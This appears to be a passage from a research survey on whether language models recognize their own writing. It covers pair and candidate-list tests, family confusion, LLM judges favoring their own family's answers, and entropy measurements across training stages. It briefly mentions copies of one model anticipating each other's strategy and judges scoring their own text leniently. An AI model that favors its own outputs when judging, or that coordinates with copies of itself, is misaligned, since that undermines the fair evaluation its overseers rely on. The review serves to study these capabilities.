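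The assistant's results across the four datasets also suggest that it may rely on the contrast between assistant prose and ordinary human prose. It did best on SAD, where the human texts include forum posts, and worst on DOLLY, where people answered written instructions as an assistant would. A model that relies on this contrast should have the most trouble with people who write like assistants. But four datasets that differ in many ways can't establish this, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, did better than Llama 3 on the DOLLY texts.

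The base model never did meaningfully better than chance at recognizing its own text. It could also barely, if at all, tell the assistant's text from human text, so the varied style of its own output can't fully explain its failure. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference between the two models to the assistant's exposure to its own outputs in post-training. They found little sign that the assistant succeeded instead by judging how predictable each text was to it.

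Their pair tests cast doubt on the idea that Llama 3 learned its own style in particular. If it had, that knowledge should have helped it against GPT-4 or Claude 2 after trimming, but it helped very little. Both results would be explained if Llama 3 had learned how assistants write and that it is an assistant. The base model's failure may also have a simpler cause. Post-training teaches a model to treat "you" in a question as referring to itself. Without that training, a base model may distinguish the two texts but have no reason to connect either of them with the "you" in the prompt.

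After finding that the model had difficulty telling its own text from other assistants' text, the team used only human text as the contrast for the rest of the paper, including their search for a self-recognition signal inside the model. That made the effect easier to study, but their later results leave it unclear whether the model recognizes its own text specifically or AI assistants' text in general.

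### Finding another model's edit

In a newer experiment, *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues tested whether models can find changes to their own writing. One model wrote a story, another model (or sometimes the same one) rewrote part of it, and the original writer had to identify the rewritten part. Across six frontier models and 36,000 stories, the writers consistently beat chance, but their accuracy varied a great deal with the pair of models. Some models' edits were much easier to find than others', and model A could be better at finding model B's edits than B was at finding A's.

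Models wrote both the stories and the edits, so the style that assistants share can't reveal an edit. The results are therefore good evidence that models differ enough for models to notice. They are weaker evidence of self-recognition, because even a reader unfamiliar with the writer could compare each passage with the rest of the story and find the one that doesn't match. An edit can also stand out because it fits badly into the plot. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could give the same stories to a third model. If it found the edits as often as the writer did, the writer's knowledge of its own style would not have helped.

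Accuracy fell as the stories grew longer, and edits near the beginning or the end were the hardest to find. A longer story mostly adds unedited text, and so more places where the edit might be, which may explain why the extra text didn't help. Edits near the ends may be harder to find because models look for a mismatch with the surrounding text, and a passage at either end has text on only one side.

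### A benchmark with only human alternatives

The self-recognition task in AwarenessBench, which Li and colleagues presented at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, compares each model's text only with human text. It covers 18 models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model receives the first 128 characters of a human text and continues it. The test then pairs the model's continuation with the person's original and labels the two authors "Entity 1" and "Entity 2".

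In half of the task, the model has to say which entity it is. In the other half, it sees an example pair of texts, one from each of two entities, and then has to match the texts of a new pair to the same two entities. Guessing scores 50% on each half. The matching half requires no self-knowledge, since any careful reader could compare the new texts with the examples. If the halves count equally, a model that matched styles perfectly but could only guess which entity it was would score 75%.

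Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to score above 50 out of 100 on every ability in the benchmark, so it beat chance on self-recognition. Li and colleagues also report the share of the gap between chance and a perfect score that the average model closed on each ability. Only two abilities, neither of them self-recognition, exceeded the range of 22% to 46%. This implies that the average self-recognition score was at most about 73%, slightly less than a model would earn from perfect matching alone.

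The human benchmark for this task is based on a pilot with only three people, who all got everything right. Li and colleagues then left the task out of the main human test and assigned people a fixed score of 100%. That assumed score is one of only two components in their human figure for self-awareness. They report that even the weakest group of people far outscored the typical model on self-awareness.

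Li and colleagues compare the task to a person distinguishing their own painting from a Van Gogh. Someone who had forgotten all their own paintings could still pass, because they would know they weren't Van Gogh. A model can likewise pass using only the fact that it isn't a person, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether GPT-5 could tell its own continuation from one by Claude.

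## Tests among many language models

When every candidate author is a language model, a model can't identify its own text by picking whichever one sounds machine-written. Davidson and colleagues (2024) and Bai and colleagues (2025) each ran a large test of this kind and concluded that models don't consistently recognize their own text. A 2026 study with fairer scoring found that many models do a little better than chance and a few do much better, though it can't fully separate recognizing a text from preferring it.

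### Security questions

Davidson and colleagues adapted the security questions that banks use to check a customer's identity, such as the name of a first teacher. They asked ten models to write questions whose answers would show whether another copy of the same model or a different model had replied. The models ranged from small ones such as Llama 3 8B to some of the strongest of early 2024, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4. All ten then answered a sample of all the questions without being told what they were for. Finally, each model was shown a question with two, three or five answers, always including its own, and asked to pick the one it had written. Each model made more than 45,000 of these choices.

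The team filtered out answers that named a model or its developer and varied the order of the rest. They also repeated the test with answers limited to about 100 or 250 words.

Many of the questions required an arbitrary choice, such as making up a being with three special powers. These questions have no right answer, so a model that could predict its own habits could use them to recognize its answer. Other questions were small tasks, such as counting how often the letter "e" appears in a sentence about a fox and a dog. The ten models' counts ranged from three to eight. A count like that helps a model recognize its answer only if it can predict how it tends to miscount. Llama 3 8B also opened its reply with "A classic sentence!", a kind of habit that a model might more plausibly be able to predict.

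Models did no better on questions they had written than on other models' questions. When picking their own answer out of two, some models averaged above 50% and others well below it. In the earlier example of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5, Opus chose its own answer 88% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 30%, so both models usually picked Opus's answer as their own.

### Picking the best answer

Across the panel, stronger models likewise tended to pick their own answers, and weaker models tended to pick the stronger models' answers. The resulting order resembled the models' ranking on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, with GPT-4 as the clear exception. A model that couldn't recognize its own text and guessed would score 50%, so guessing doesn't explain GPT-3.5's score of 30%. Davidson and colleagues concluded that models asked to find their own answer pick the one that seems best.

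They checked this by showing models the same answers and asking which one they preferred, without mentioning authorship. Some figures changed, but the overall pattern stayed the same. This fits the "best answer" explanation, although a model that recognized its own text and favored it would also give matching replies to the two questions. That alternative can't explain why GPT-3.5 picked Opus's answers. For a strong model such as Opus, both explanations remain possible.

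In another control, the team hid the questions and showed each model two answers to different questions. Without the questions, it is hard to judge which answer is better, but habits of style are still visible. Many models' scores moved toward 50%, which suggests that they had been relying on quality more than style. The evidence isn't decisive, because style is also harder to compare when the texts are about different things.

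Davidson and colleagues suggest that post-training could produce this behavior. Developers often train a model to produce answers that earn high ratings, so the model may treat any such answer as one it could have written. If developers collect ratings from large groups of people with similar tastes, their models will tend to agree about which answers are best. The team did not test this explanation directly.

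On a few questions, models did far better than their averages. In the pair tests, each model had 18 trials per question, with nine rival answers shown in two orders. Scoring above 90% means getting at least 17 right, which would happen by guessing on about one question in 14,000. One model did this on about 11% of questions when answers were limited to 100 words. With no limit, no model did it on more than 3%. However, the model's own answer is the same text in all 18 trials, so a model can pick it nearly every time if it is unusually good or distinctive.

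The team often found a preamble, a refusal or unusual formatting in the answers to these questions. Claude 3 Opus tended to say that it couldn't help because it was an AI, and then answer hypothetically. Llama 3 70B tended to compliment the user. With the 100-word limit, Opus picked its own answer 82% of the time when that answer had a preamble and 62% when it had neither a preamble nor a refusal. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 80% and 67%. Preambles made no difference to Cohere's Command R+, which scored about 37% either way. Some models may therefore have been able to recognize their own answers by a visible habit. Davidson and colleagues think a series of well-chosen questions could let a model identify itself, but the model would need to know which questions to ask.

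Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, choose 20 items from a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients. Each model did this 30 times. A simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% for guessing, so the selections differed recognizably between models even though the models had written nothing.

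The same ten models then rated all the selections, with no authors' names attached. Seven of them gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. Much of this advantage reflected quality, because the selections that scored well with the models that made them often scored well with the other judges too. Chae and colleagues adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The remaining advantage was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale.

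When the team labeled a selection as the judge's own, the judge scored it about 0.4 points higher than when the label credited another model, whether or not the label was true. If the judges had recognized their own selections without labels, they would probably have favored those too. The experiment never asked them to identify the author, so this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that a model's choices can contain identifying patterns that the model doesn't use.

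### Ten models from 2025

Bai and colleagues tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Together, the models wrote 1,000 texts of about 100 words each and 1,000 of about 500 words each, on subjects such as remote work, renewable energy and a day in a smart city.

In the single-text test, mean accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. Always answering "no" would score 90%, and no model did better than that. In the candidate-list test, accuracy was 10.3% on short texts and 10.9% on long ones, compared with 10% for guessing. (One passage of the paper reverses these two figures, but the confidence intervals and significance tests fit the order given here.) Bai and colleagues describe the results as a consistent failure of self-recognition.

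The candidate-list results support that description better than the single-text results do.

### What an accuracy below 90% leaves open

A model can score below 90% and still tell its own texts from others. Suppose it claims 60% of its own texts and 30% of everyone else's. Only a tenth of the texts are its own, so its accuracy is

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 70% = 69%.

This accuracy is far below the 90% that always answering "no" would achieve. But the model is twice as likely to say it wrote a text when it did, and with 100 of its own texts and 900 others, so large a gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its accuracy is 65% when the two groups of texts are given equal weight.

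The second measure that Bai and colleagues use, F1, doesn't settle the matter either. If h is the share of its own texts that a model claims and f is the share of other texts it claims, then in this test

F1 = 2h / (1 + h + 9f).

The model in the example gets an F1 of 28%. Bai and colleagues report that every model's F1 was below 30% and treat this as further evidence of failure. They also discount the higher F1 scores of GLM-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash because those models claimed many texts by others. But a model can make many false claims and still have some ability to recognize its own texts, if it claims a larger share of them than of the others.

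The published figures are enough to answer this for some models. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only model that answered "yes" to most of the long texts, so the lowest accuracy on those texts, 11.4%, must be Gemini's. To score that low, it must have claimed about 98% of the other texts, even if it also claimed all its own. Its equal-weight accuracy was therefore at most 51%, so it still counts as a failure.

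GLM-4.5 probably also failed to tell its own text from other text. It labeled nearly half of the texts as its own, and the lowest accuracy of any model on the short texts was 47.9%. If that score was GLM-4.5's, it correctly labeled less than 40% of its own short texts and wrongly labeled about half of the others as its own.

DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok claimed almost none of the texts as their own, so little can be inferred from their answers about their ability. GPT-5's written reasoning in one case suggests why. It leaned toward "no" because claiming authorship "without certainty isn't a good idea". A model that follows this rule will deny writing its own texts even if it has some evidence that it wrote them. Bai and colleagues looked only at the answers, not the probabilities behind them, so they could not have seen such evidence.

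The lower accuracy on longer texts is also weak evidence that length makes recognition harder in general. Mean accuracy fell by about ten points between the short and long texts, but Gemini alone accounts for between four and eight of those points. Its written reasoning was more detailed on the long texts, and it said it had written far more of them, which shows that this one model became readier to answer "yes".

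The candidate-list results don't depend on the 90% baseline. Suppose a model other than GPT-4.1 always names itself when given its own text and answers "GPT-4.1" to everything else. It will be right about 20% of the time, because it gets both its own texts and GPT-4.1's right. The models actually averaged about 10%, so few of them could have been doing this. Five of the ten models never named themselves on the short texts, and six never did on the long ones. GPT-4.1 named itself every time, which is no better as evidence of recognition.

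These results show that the models couldn't do the task as set. They are weaker evidence about whether a model can recognize its own style, partly because a model may not be able to pick out its own name on the list, as happened with GPT-5. The test also records only a model's first choice, so a model that slightly raises its estimate for the right author but still rates GPT-4.1 as more likely gets no credit.

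### A bias toward famous names

In their first choices, the models attributed 94.0% of the short texts and 97.7% of the long ones to GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40%. GPT-4.1 was the usual answer regardless of the text's source, though Grok 4 favored Claude. The objection to the 90% baseline does not affect this result either, because the result concerns which names the models gave.

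Bai and colleagues read the reasoning that GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and GLM produced before answering. The models often described GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini as the top tier and attributed good writing to them. They also drew conclusions from the names on the list, reasoning in one trace that a model with "flash" in its name might favor speed over depth, and expecting in others that Chinese models would write English a little differently. This is another form of the "best answer" explanation, because a model that associates good writing with a few famous families will attribute a well-written text by Qwen or Kimi to GPT or Claude.

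Some traces did discuss style, including the one in which GPT-5 attributed Gemini's habit of writing "not merely" to Claude. A written explanation may not give the real cause of an answer, but the team could check the reason stated here, and it was wrong.

To test whether the models did poorly because they didn't know who the possible authors were, Bai and colleagues repeated the tests with a hint that one of the ten named models had written the text. The results barely changed. GPT-4.1's F1 improved somewhat in the single-text test, but accuracy in the candidate-list test stayed around 10%, and the models still favored GPT and Claude.

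The hint added almost nothing in the candidate-list test, because the model already had the ten names. In the single-text test, the hint told the model that there were ten possible authors, which gave a cautious model another reason to answer "no". A better test would have used each model's own writing for half of the texts and told the model so.

### Newer tests with balanced scores

In their single-text tests, St. Amand and colleagues ran 21 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on 250 prompts that asked for article summaries, everyday help, answers to sensitive questions and computer code. Under their equal-weight scoring, a model gained nothing by always answering "no".

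Models' ability to recognize their own text was again strongly linked to quality. In a separate test, the team asked the models which text was better instead of which was their own. When models compared pairs of texts, how often a model preferred its own accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in how well it recognized its own text, depending on the kind of text. Models also recognized their own text much better when the other text came from a weak model than when it came from a strong one.

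To allow for this, the team used Elo scores from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They estimated how accurate each model would be against a rival with the same Elo score. The table gives these estimates for some of the models. Guessing is right 50% of the time in both tests.

| Model | Pair test | Single-text test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4% | 51.4% |
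| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 60.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 56.0% | 49.9% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 51.5% | 49.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44.0% | 45.9% |
| Average over all models tested | 59.9% | 54.0% |

(The figures for Qwen, Claude Opus and Kimi are for the versions that answered without reasoning first.)

The team produced these estimates for 23 set-ups, counting some models twice because it ran them both with and without reasoning. Of the 23, 17 scored clearly above chance on pairs of texts, and 19 did so on single texts. These results are hard to reconcile with a general inability of models to recognize their own text. Bai and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2. With balanced scoring, their negative conclusion holds for Kimi K2 on single texts but looks too strong for GPT-4.1.

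Even so, the estimates don't prove that the models recognized their own style. An Elo score summarizes many people's overall opinion of a model's answers, so two models with equal scores can still differ a good deal at summarizing or coding. A model's preference for its own writing style could also raise its score. St. Amand and colleagues did not control for length or for whether the answers were correct.

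Across all the pair tests, stronger models did better, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.80 between a model's Elo score and its accuracy. The correlations fell to between 0.03 and 0.27 when the researchers counted only pairs of models within 20 Elo points of each other. Much of the strong models' apparent skill therefore came from being paired with weaker models. Some models still beat chance in the close pairs, but there were too few comparisons to rank the models reliably, and many were between models from the same developer.

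Visible habits helped here, as preambles had for Claude 3 Opus. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, refused to answer most of the sensitive questions, and it recognized its own replies to them much better when judging single texts than when judging pairs. A refusal can be a useful clue when few other models refuse, but recognizing one doesn't show whether a model could recognize its own prose on another subject.

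### What the newest models know about each other

In late 2026, Desai and colleagues collected models' attributions of stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by 34 models from 11 developers. The results show that models recognize other models' writing much better than they did in the test by Bai and colleagues. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the developer of texts by GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, both released after it, about as accurately as it did for other texts from OpenAI and Google.

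GPT-6.1 Sol and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still showed the old bias, mostly answering OpenAI or Anthropic regardless of who had written the text. GPT-6.1 Sol named the right developer for 59% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so for 29%. Both were almost never right about the other eight developers.

The three more accurate models, Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, also described each developer's style similarly. They associated GPT with hedged claims and with pointing out gaps in the evidence, Claude with dry wit and quiet endings, and Gemini with piled-up adjectives and stock phrases. They cited each of these features significantly more often for one developer's texts than for any other's. This is much better evidence that models know these styles than GPT-5's mistaken remark about "not merely".

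The improvement may be partly due to different prompts, not only to newer models. Desai and colleagues asked for a list of observations, with quotations from the text, before the final answer, while Bai and colleagues asked only for a name. Desai and colleagues found that asking for the observations first improved accuracy in a separate test of whether a person or a machine had supplied a text's ideas and wording. A fair comparison would give both sets of models the same prompt.

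A model that is good at judging machine text isn't necessarily better at judging its own. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models whether a person or a machine had written each text. They found that the models had no consistent advantage on text they had written themselves.

A Claude model that knew what Opus 5.5 knows, and knew that it was a Claude, could reject almost every text by GPT or Gemini as not its own. It would have much less evidence to use if another Claude had written the text. Like Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 could rarely name the exact model that wrote a text when that model was released in 2026. When it got the developer right, it usually named one of that developer's older models.

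## Confusion between models of the same family

Related models share much of their data and training, so a model should have more trouble telling its own text from a related model's than from an unrelated model's. Experiments partly support this prediction, but in some cases a model fairly easily rejects a related model's text as not its own.

Models can be related in several ways. An assistant and its base model share the same pretraining, but only the assistant has been post-trained. Different sizes of one release, such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, have separate weights but usually similar training data and post-training. Between successive versions, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the developer may have changed almost anything. A fine-tuned variant is an existing model trained a little further, often on a narrow task.

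### How predictable a relative's text is

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the text has n tokens and the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came in position i, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ).

A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token in the text a probability of 1. A perplexity of 10 means it did as well as if it had spread its probability evenly over ten tokens at each step. Unlike entropy, perplexity depends on which tokens the text contains.

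Ackerman and Panickssery measured Llama3-8b-Instruct's perplexity on its own news summaries and on other authors' summaries of the same articles. The table gives the median ratio of its perplexity on its own summary to its perplexity on the other summary. A ratio below 1 means that its own summary was usually more predictable to the model, and the brackets give the share of pairs in which this was so.

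| Other author | CNN/DailyMail | XSUM |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 0.53 (80%) | 0.91 (54%) |
| Claude 2 | 0.52 (88%) | 0.72 (71%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.71 (72%) | 0.75 (68%) |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 (65%) | 0.59 (77%) |
| Llama 2 7B (chat) | 0.92 (56%) | 0.63 (76%) |
| Llama 2 13B (chat) | 1.1 (46%) | 0.94 (53%) |
| Its own base model | 1.1 (46%) | 0.85 (56%) |

On CNN/DailyMail, summaries from models more closely related to Llama 3 were harder to tell from its own by predictability. If Llama 3 always claimed the more predictable summary as its own, it would be right 88% of the time against Claude 2, but only 46% of the time against Llama 2 13B or its own base model. The pattern was less consistent on XSUM, where human summaries were almost as predictable as Llama 3's own, and Llama 2 7B's were less predictable than Claude 2's. Even there, text from Llama 2 13B and the base model was closest to Llama 3's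 own.

Llama 3 made little use of this signal. The correlation between relative perplexity and its choices was highest in comparisons with the base model, at 0.16 on DOLLY and 0.14 on SAD. Usually the model was slightly more inclined to claim its own text when that text was less predictable, the opposite of what using the signal would produce. The table therefore shows how similar the texts were, but it doesn't explain how Llama 3 chose between them.

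### An assistant and its base model

Llama 3's closest relative by training is its own base model, whose text was about as predictable to Llama 3 as the text it wrote itself. Yet after the researchers trimmed all the texts to equal length, the base model was the only model whose text Llama 3 could still recognize as not its own. Post-training seems to have made the two models' writing differ in ways that perplexity doesn't measure, and any careful reader could identify the base model's text by its occasional nonsense.

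The result isn't general. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was about as confident that it had written its base model's one-sentence summaries as its own. Llama 3 itself seems to have failed against its base model on SAD before trimming, since the base model is the only other model in the length and perplexity figures for that dataset. The base model's continuations were nearly twice as long as the assistant's, which would mislead a model that treats length as a sign of its own writing.

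The Llama 2 chat models are more distantly related to Llama 3, but they have been through post-training. After trimming, Llama 3 mostly failed to tell its own summaries from theirs. But it did little better against GPT and Claude models, so this result doesn't show that summaries from its own family were especially hard to distinguish.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The clearest evidence against a simple effect of model family comes from GPT-4. In the pair tests by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 was no better at telling its own summaries from Llama 2's than from GPT-3.5's. If being in the same family made texts harder to tell apart, Llama 2's summaries should have been easier to distinguish. They should also have been easier if models pick the better text, because human readers saw a larger gap in quality between GPT-4 and Llama 2 than between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

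The same models gave a different result when they judged one summary at a time. GPT-4's relative score was lowest against GPT-3.5 on both collections, though only narrowly on CNN/DailyMail. This could be because the two models belong to the same family, or because of the quality of their summaries.

GPT-3.5 had trouble telling its own summaries from GPT-4's, but the results don't point to family resemblance as the cause. It mistook Llama 2's summaries for its own almost as readily as GPT-4's, and after training on labeled pairs it scored the same against both models. If GPT-3.5's summaries had resembled GPT-4's much more than Llama 2's, the trained model should have done worse against GPT-4.

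### Sizes of one release

The models that Davidson and colleagues tested included three sizes of Claude 3 (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) and two of Llama 3. Weaker models tended to pick stronger models' answers, so a small model that picks the answer of a larger model from the same family may do so because the answer is better, not because it resembles its own.

The siblings shared visible habits. When asked to count the letter "e" in the sentence about the fox and the dog, Opus and Haiku gave the same reply word for word, except that Opus counted five and Haiku counted eight (the correct count is three). Both Llama 3 models wrote that they "found that the letter" occurs four times. Preambles helped the smaller Llama 3 model pick its own answers, as they had helped the larger one. With a 100-word limit, it picked its own answer 65% of the time when that answer had a preamble and 55% when it had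 neither a preamble nor a refusal. A shared habit can help a model tell its own answers from those of other families, but it helps much less with a sibling's answers.

Davidson and colleagues also compared the models' answers using MAUVE, which measures how closely two collections of text resemble each other. A separate program converts each answer into numbers representing its content and style, and MAUVE compares the distributions of these numbers for two models. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a score near 1 means the two collections are hard to tell apart. Models from the same family generally gave similar answers, except for Claude 3 Opus, perhaps because it so often began by declining to answer. Some unrelated models also gave similar answers, and the models' answers became less similar as they got longer.

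*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found a similar pattern in the content of texts that sixteen models wrote with almost no instructions. Models from the same family produced highly similar content, except for the DeepSeek models, and a model's size or style of reasoning made only a minor difference.

Even an outside classifier has difficulty telling models of the same family apart. Modarres and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish Llama-3.1-8B from another Llama model. Classifiers using a single type of evidence, such as word choice or sentence style, were 57% to 61% accurate, and combining the types raised accuracy to about 66%. Accuracy varied a good deal between families. A model judging its own text, without the classifiers' labeled examples, would probably not do much better on the same pairs.

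### Successive versions

*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) tested whether a statistical method could tell which of four models had written texts of about 300 tokens. The method reliably separated models from different families, and its errors were concentrated on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. These two were harder to tell apart when one of them served as the evaluator than when the other did.

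*FAID* (2025) argues for treating a model family's variants as a single author. It reports that three Gemini models (1.5 Flash, 2.0 and 2.0 Flash) used words and short phrases with nearly the same frequencies across 500 research abstracts. This evidence is weaker than it looks because many of the shared words were technical terms, which any model writing about the same research would use.

A family's style can also change between versions. When Ko and colleagues tested their classifier on model versions it hadn't been trained on, it was less accurate the further a version was from the one in its training data. It labeled 32.5% of the Gemini texts and 13.7% of the GPT texts as Claude's. When the style has changed like this, a newer version might mistake its predecessor's text for another developer's.

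There appear to be no published tests of whether a current model can tell its own text from its predecessor's. Yuan and colleagues tested suitable models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, and DeepSeek V3 and V4, but asked them only whether a person or a machine had written each text. St. Amand and colleagues included related models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but analyzed the results by model strength, not by family. A direct test would ask a model to pick out its own text from pairs in which the other text came from either its predecessor or an unrelated model of similar strength. If the model did worse against its predecessor, a difference in text quality would be an unlikely explanation.

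### Judges that favor their own family

Developers often use language models to judge which of two answers is better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether such judges favor answers from other models in their own family. They used models from four families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, and collected 9,312 judgments, none of which involved the judge's own text.

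Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Comparing how one judge treated its own family and the others would be misleading. The Qwen models wrote the best answers, so even a fair Qwen judge would often choose them. The table shows how often each family's answers won, counting a pair as half a win if the judge's choice changed when the order of the answers changed.

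| Family of the answer | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every model family did 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points better when the judge came from the same family. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for quality, including with ratings from people who didn't know which model had written each text.

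Part of the reason may be that text from the judge's own family is easier for it to predict. The judges' average log probability per token was −0.69 for text from their own family and −1.38 for text from others, which corresponds to perplexities of about 2 and 4. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated effect of family by 61%. Awuni and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish a cause, since something else could make text from the same family both more predictable and more appealing.

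These judges only had to say which answer was better, so their choices show a preference but don't establish recognition. A judge can favor a familiar style without connecting it to itself or its family. Llama3-8b-Instruct also shows that preference and recognition can differ, because a text's predictability had little to do with whether the model claimed it. But a preference can still affect a recognition test. If a model claims whichever text it prefers, and it prefers its relatives' style, it will claim their texts without recognizing them.

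### Whether claiming a relative's text is an error

If "own text" means text by the same model, a model that claims a sibling's text is making an error. But it isn't always clear what counts as the same model. Davidson and colleagues note that they couldn't tell whether developers had changed the closed models during their experiments. If so, a model might have been judging answers written by a slightly different model.

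Fine-tuned variants make the problem clearer. Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to pick out its own summaries, using summaries it had written before that training. The trained model was strictly a variant of the model that wrote them, but they counted its claims of authorship as correct. That is reasonable if the training barely changed how the model writes. They also had judges compare summaries by the original models with summaries by the fine-tuned ones. Excluding runs in which training had damaged the writing, the average preference for the fine-tuned models' text was 0.46, close to indifference. They didn't test whether a model could tell the two sets of summaries apart.

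Whether it matters that a model mistakes a sibling's text for its own depends on the purpose of the test. Davidson and colleagues worry that if two copies of one model act as lawyers for opposing sides, one could work out the other's strategy by asking what it would do itself. This would work less reliably between siblings, so the exact model matters in that case. If the worry is that a model will judge text too leniently when it thinks the text is its own, mistaking a sibling's text for its own could do the same harm as claiming a copy's.

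A model that mistakes text from other models in its family for its own, but rejects text from unrelated assistants, must have detected something the family shares. GPT-3.5 didn't show this pattern, because it also claimed Llama 2's summaries as its own.

### Scoring by family

Counting an answer as correct if it names the right family gives credit for partial knowledge and can raise scores a great deal. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 10.7% of texts, the right family for 41.0% and the right developer for 59.9%.

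It also changes what a guesser scores. Three of the ten models that Bai and colleagues tested were GPT models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5), and the other seven each came from a different family. Always answering "GPT-4.1" scores 10% when only the exact model counts, but always answering "GPT" scores 30% by family. If a model names GPT in a fraction g of its answers, regardless of the text, and other families on the list in the rest, its expected score is

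family accuracy = 0.3g + 0.1(1 − g) = 0.1 + 0.2g.

A model that named GPT 90% of the time would score 28% even if it couldn't recognize any family's text. Since the models in this study named GPT or Claude almost every time, a family score is weak evidence of recognition unless it is well above 30%. Giving each of the eight families equal weight would remove the advantage of favoring GPT, because always answering "GPT" would then score 12.5%, the same as picking a family at random.

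Scoring by exact model can be unfair in the opposite direction. Suppose GPT-4.1 labeled every text by a GPT model, and no others, as its own. It would be right about its own 100 texts and the 700 from other families, but wrong about the 200 from other GPT models. Its accuracy would be 80%, below the 90% it would get by always answering "no", even though it had perfectly separated GPT texts from the rest.

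None of the three GPT models did this, since a model that did would have an F1 of 50% and no model in the study reached 30%. Bai and colleagues also note that the other seven models had no siblings in the pool, so they could have identified their own text from their family's style alone. In a small trial, the team asked for the family instead of the exact model, and the models did no better. Confusion between siblings therefore can't explain most of the failures in that study.

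## Measurements inside the model

A model can fail a recognition test and still process its own text differently from other text. Researchers can check for this in open models, where they can record everything the model computes. For every token, each of the model's several dozen layers produces a long list of numbers called activations, and the last layer's activations determine the probability of each possible next token. Researchers can measure those probabilities, read the activations, or change them and see whether the model's answer changes.

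Few of these studies compared a model's own text with text from other models. As in behavioral tests, only that comparison can distinguish the model's own style from the style that assistants share.

### Entropy on five models' answers

G. and Lindsey compared models' own text with other models' text. Five assistant models from different families (Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B, Gemma-2-27B, DeepSeek-67B and Yi-1.5-34B) answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work and what causes earthquakes. Each model then read all five sets of answers, formatted as though it had just written them. The researchers measured each model's average entropy as it read, without asking it who had written the answers.

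Suppose that, partway through its own answer, a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, for an entropy of 0.39 nats. At a similar point in another model's answer, the first model gives the same tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for an entropy of 0.80 nats. The same token is most likely in both cases, but its probability is lower in the second, where the entropy is 0.41 nats higher.

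All five models had their lowest average entropy on their own answers. One model's answers being easy to predict can't explain this, because all five would then have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers. If each model's lowest entropy had fallen on one of the five authors at random, all five would have matched themselves about once in 3,125 tries. The result held when the researchers told all five models to answer as a pirate, and again when they told them to answer as a scientist, so the differences between the models go beyond their usual tone.

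The shared assistant style can't produce this pattern, so the pattern is good evidence that a model's own signature affects how it processes text. But the figures are averages over 20 simple questions and don't show how reliably entropy would identify a single answer. The experiment also didn't include closely related models, so it can't show whether Llama-3.1-70B would be less confident on answers from a similar-sized Llama model than on its own.

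G. and Lindsey also report a much larger gap, with a median of 0.02 nats on Llama's own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text. These texts differ in genre and formatting as well as author, so the gap is weak evidence about recognition.

### The effects of size and post-training

The entropy advantage grew with each step up in model size, from close to zero at about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. At the 2-billion size, a model's entropy on its own text was sometimes slightly higher than on other text. However, the comparison answers always came from the original five models, which are all large. Their polished answers may be easy for a small model to predict, which could hide a small advantage for its own text.

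Base models showed no such advantage. Llama's base model had nearly the same entropy on the assistant's answers as on those of the other four models. To find out when the advantage appears, the researchers took a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model after each stage of training and compared its entropy on its own text with its entropy on text by the original five models.

| Stage | Text formatted as the assistant's reply | Text formatted as the user's, or unformatted |
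|---|---|---|
| Base model | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower on its own text | Higher on its own text |
| After preference optimization | Lower on its own text | Lower on its own text |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with a wider gap |

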